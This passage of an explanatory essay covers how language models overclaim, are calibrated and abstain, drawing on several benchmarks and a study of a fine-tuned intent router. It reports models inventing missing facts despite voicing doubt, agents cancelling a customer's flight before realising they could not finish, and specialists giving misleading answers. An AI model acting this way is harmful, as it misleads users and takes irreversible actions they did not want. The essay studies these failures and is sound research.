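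Real expertise has the opposite effect. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) combined 17 of the team's studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less, especially if they also felt expert. The journal that published it, OBHDP (2024), calls this protection "modest". A little education may not protect people, since *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) found that students overclaimed more after an introductory finance class than students in a comparison class did.

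These results are partly reassuring about specialists outside their field, because a cardiologist who feels expert in cardiology has no particular reason to feel expert in tenancy law. The risk of overconfidence is probably greatest when an unfamiliar case resembles the ones a specialist usually sees, as when a lung disease looks like heart failure. But the experiments measured only what people said they knew, not how they would decide whether to treat a patient or refer them to a colleague.

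### Invented terms and specialized models

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, gave language models a similar test. They recombined parts of real names and terms to make more than 62,000 new ones, such as the medical term "Convulorrhea", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then measured

hallucination rate = (responses that do not abstain) / (all questions about invented terms)

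Three of the models were specialists, which they tested on invented terms from the models' own fields:

| Specialized model | Field | Rate for general counterpart | Rate for specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, 4 billion | Medicine | 90.1% | 47.2% |
| BioMistral, 7 billion | Medicine | 66.8% | 76.0% |
| SaulLM, 7 billion | Law | 63.8% | 89.7% |

Specialization roughly halved the rate of overclaiming for MedGemma but raised it for the two other models, so its effect is not consistent. These models are small, and the test does not show how a medical model responds to invented legal terms.

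The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Six general models gave wrong answers 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether a term existed, but 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant. The models could often identify a term as invented, but they did so less often when the question assumed it was real. This is a practical problem because patients usually ask how to treat a disease without first asking whether it exists.

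A specialized model can also misjudge where its field ends. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* tested whether the medical model UltraMedical and its general counterpart could tell specialized terms from ordinary ones in clinical notes. In 368 cases only UltraMedical was wrong, and in 367 of these it labeled an ordinary term as specialized. In 197 cases only the general model was wrong, and in nearly all of these it labeled a specialized term as ordinary. If UltraMedical had to decide which questions were medical, it might also include too many.

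### Measuring confidence and restraint

To measure a model's calibration, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = the sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 (75 percent) right. It answers another 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 (60 percent) right. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the questions, or 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

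As with Tetlock's forecasters, good calibration isn't enough. The same model, which gets 69 of the 100 questions right, would have no calibration error if it reported 69 percent confidence on every question, but its confidence would then be no help in deciding which questions to refer.

Abstention means declining to answer, or referring the case on, when one lacks the competence or the facts. Suppose a right answer is worth G, a wrong one costs C, and a referral is worth nothing. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

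p × G > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (G + C)

If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −8, the model should answer only when p is above 0.89. Because it is overconfident, the model in the example would answer the 60 questions on which it is 90 percent confident, when it should refer them. It is right on only 75 percent of them, so its average score per answer is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 8 = −1.25.

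Researchers evaluate abstention with two further measures:

recall = (correct abstentions) / (cases that called for abstention)

precision = (correct abstentions) / (all abstentions)

A model that declines every question has perfect recall in identifying unanswerable questions, but low precision when most questions are answerable. Jung and Gonen found a mild version of this problem in which the models that declined most often on invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones.

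The testing company Artificial Analysis combines knowledge and restraint in one score, which counts right answers minus wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. Artificial Analysis gives no penalty for declining. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, adds how seldom this model guesses wrongly. On this benchmark, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model doesn't get right. The remaining figures follow approximately from these scores:

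| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gave about eleven times as many wrong answers. A model can therefore have more knowledge and still be worse at recognizing the limits of that knowledge. Both are general models, and the questions test factual recall, so the scores show how far restraint has improved but not how a specialist would behave.

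### How training changes confidence

Ordinary fine-tuning often makes calibration worse. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that standard supervised fine-tuning on one dataset raised the Brier score by 14.7 points on a general test of truthfulness. A gentler method limited the rise to 9.1 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can change a lot after a single pass through the training data. A developer who measured it only before fine-tuning could therefore be badly misled.

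Calibration can also suffer without narrow training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models with general instruction training were significantly worse calibrated than the pretrained models they came from. By contrast, in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to state how confident it was, and its calibration improved even in subjects outside that training, including medicine and law, while its accuracy barely changed. This is some of the best evidence that a model's awareness of its limits can transfer between fields.

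Training in long reasoning seems to have made earlier models less likely to abstain when they can't properly answer a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information. In one, a dog owner says a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and asks how much to give. The right response is to ask what the dog weighs. On one set of incomplete medical cases, models almost never abstained.

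Kirichenko's team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models abstained from answering 24 percent less often on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of the reasoning training. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but did not abstain when it wasn't.

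Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the rewards are to blame, because reinforcement learning for correct final answers favors a definite response. More reasoning can help, though. When Jung and Gonen raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium, the share of invented terms it explained as if they were real fell from 55 to 41 percent, counting only the attempts it finished. Developers can also reward abstention directly. *TIAR* (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model and narrowed the model's gap with much larger commercial models on unanswerable questions.

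Restraint is harder for agents, which can do damage before they recognize a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should refuse or ask about. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. Some agents canceled a customer's flight, found that no suitable replacement existed, and only then reported that they could not complete the request. Skill at carrying out tasks was largely unrelated to knowing when to stop. Newer models may do better, but this finding suggests that greater skill alone won't improve their restraint.

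### A model that learned to say yes

Many companies use a small model for intent routing, which means sorting customers' messages by purpose, such as reporting a lost card or asking for a refund. In *LLM-as-Jev* (October 2026), Li and Wagle tested how training a model for this task affects its other decisions. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 95,461 multiple-choice examples. About half were intent routing and the rest were commonsense questions, so the training was narrow in format more than in subject. They then tested the model on 231 decisions of many kinds and, separately, on banking requests.

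| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on banking requests | 69.0% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy on the 231 decisions | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| "Yes" answers to 74 yes/no questions, where 35 were correct | 36 | 49 |
| Average probability given to options such as "none of these" | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.057 | 0.134 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.73 |

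The model improved at routing, but it became more likely to answer yes and more confident when it was wrong. It also nearly stopped using the fallback options, which are its only way to abstain. A model trained like this might send a question about unpaid rent to the closest medical category because it has learned that one of the listed categories almost always fits.

A likely explanation is the training data, which contained no yes/no questions and only 250 examples in which "none of these" was the right answer. In a much shorter run on 3,000 of the same examples, Li and Wagle's model gave even more "yes" answers (55), so the length of the training can't be the main cause. Their training method also penalized drift from the original model, but the penalties protected its general text and answer format, not its choices among the options.

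Li and Wagle then trained a fresh copy on 9,000 examples, a third of them intent routing and the rest reasoning tasks. The new data included questions whose correct answers were evenly split between true, false and unknown, and more cases where no listed answer was right. Accuracy returned to 81.4 percent, although the model still answered yes 44 times. This suggests that developers can train a router without making it worse at other decisions if the data include enough cases it should reject. However, Li and Wagle chose the new data after studying the model's mistakes on the same 231 decisions, so the recovery might be smaller on a fresh test.

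### Limits set from outside

If a specialist can't recognize its own limits, developers can impose them. The simplest way is a scope rule, such as "answer only questions about medicines". Kirichenko's team found that telling models when not to answer made them abstain more often. But a model still has to work out whether the rule applies, which can be unclear when a question is only partly medical, such as a parent's question about damp, asthma and rent.

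Automated vehicles can have well-defined limits. A manufacturer may allow a car to drive itself only on certain roads, below a certain speed and in good weather. These conditions are called the car's operational design domain. The car can check its position on a map and detect rain with a sensor, but there is no comparable marker of where medicine ends and law begins. Conditions can also change during a journey, so the car needs a safe way to stop or hand over control. AI agents have a similar problem. In 97 of the 263 pairs that Liu and colleagues built, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools.

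Developers can also add a separate detector that checks each request before it reaches the specialist. Suppose a medical service receives 10,000 requests, of which 2 percent are out of scope. The detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly stops 5 percent of the others. The second column shows the same detector in a service where 23.8 percent of requests are out of scope:

| | 2% out of scope | 23.8% out of scope |
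|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests | 200 | 2,380 |
| Caught | 180 | 2,142 |
| Missed | 20 | 238 |
| Proper requests wrongly stopped | 490 | 381 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 27% | 85% |

In the first service, the detector misses only 20 out-of-scope requests but stops 490 patients who asked proper medical questions. Although the detector sounds accurate, nearly three out of four alarms are false because proper requests are much more common. If making the detector less sensitive cut false alarms to 1 percent of proper requests and detection to 70 percent of out-of-scope ones, it would wrongly stop only 98 patients but miss 60 out-of-scope requests.

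The missed requests are also unlikely to be a random sample. A detector will tend to miss those that look most like ordinary medical questions, and the specialist may answer these with the most confidence. The harm depends on the subject of the requests. Giving twenty people bad recipes does less harm than leading twenty tenants to stop paying rent without giving notice.

### Referral between specialists

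Declining a request is more useful if someone else can take it. When a family doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist, the cardiologist can order tests, treat the patient or send them back with an explanation. In hospitals, other staff often decide which doctor a patient should see, so specialists are not the only ones responsible for recognizing unsuitable cases.

The e-commerce company Shopify uses a similar arrangement for AI. A general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, talks to shop owners and passes their requests to smaller specialized models. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the specialists often answered requests they should have sent back. One shop owner asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The specialist couldn't search by sex or age, so it searched for customers with labels such as "male", and the owner was told there were none. This was worse than a refusal because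 the owner had no reason to doubt the answer.

Xie's team trained the specialists to return requests they couldn't fulfill and give a reason: the request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed a function they didn't have, or belonged to another specialist. The general model could then ask a question or try another specialist. Describing these four reasons in the specialists' instructions, without any training, raised the share of correct responses from 68.5 to 70.5 percent, while training raised it to 78.9 percent.

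Nearly all of the gain came from the model that selects groups of customers, which should have abstained on an estimated 23.8 percent of its requests. The other specialist, which analyzes sales, should have abstained on under 2 percent, and its accuracy hardly changed. In a trial on 2,000 real requests, experts judged that 93 percent of the trained specialists' abstentions were correct (precision), and that the specialists abstained on 70 percent of the requests where they should have (recall).

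That may be acceptable for a list of customers, but it would be a poor safeguard for a drug dose. Shopify could add an independent check on every request, but Xie and colleagues estimate that a single checking model would cost about $90,000 for 10 million requests, compared with a one-time cost of about $3,300 to prepare the data and train the specialists. In medicine, the check could easily be worth the cost.

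Shopify's specialists can be narrow because a general model decides where each request should go. This supports part of the case for narrow systems and part of the case for breadth, since the specialists don't need broad knowledge of their own, but some component must know enough about other fields to recognize when a request belongs to one of them.

Even referring every request outside its field would not have helped the chemistry planner, because the company's request was purely chemical and the danger to the river appeared only in the recipe.
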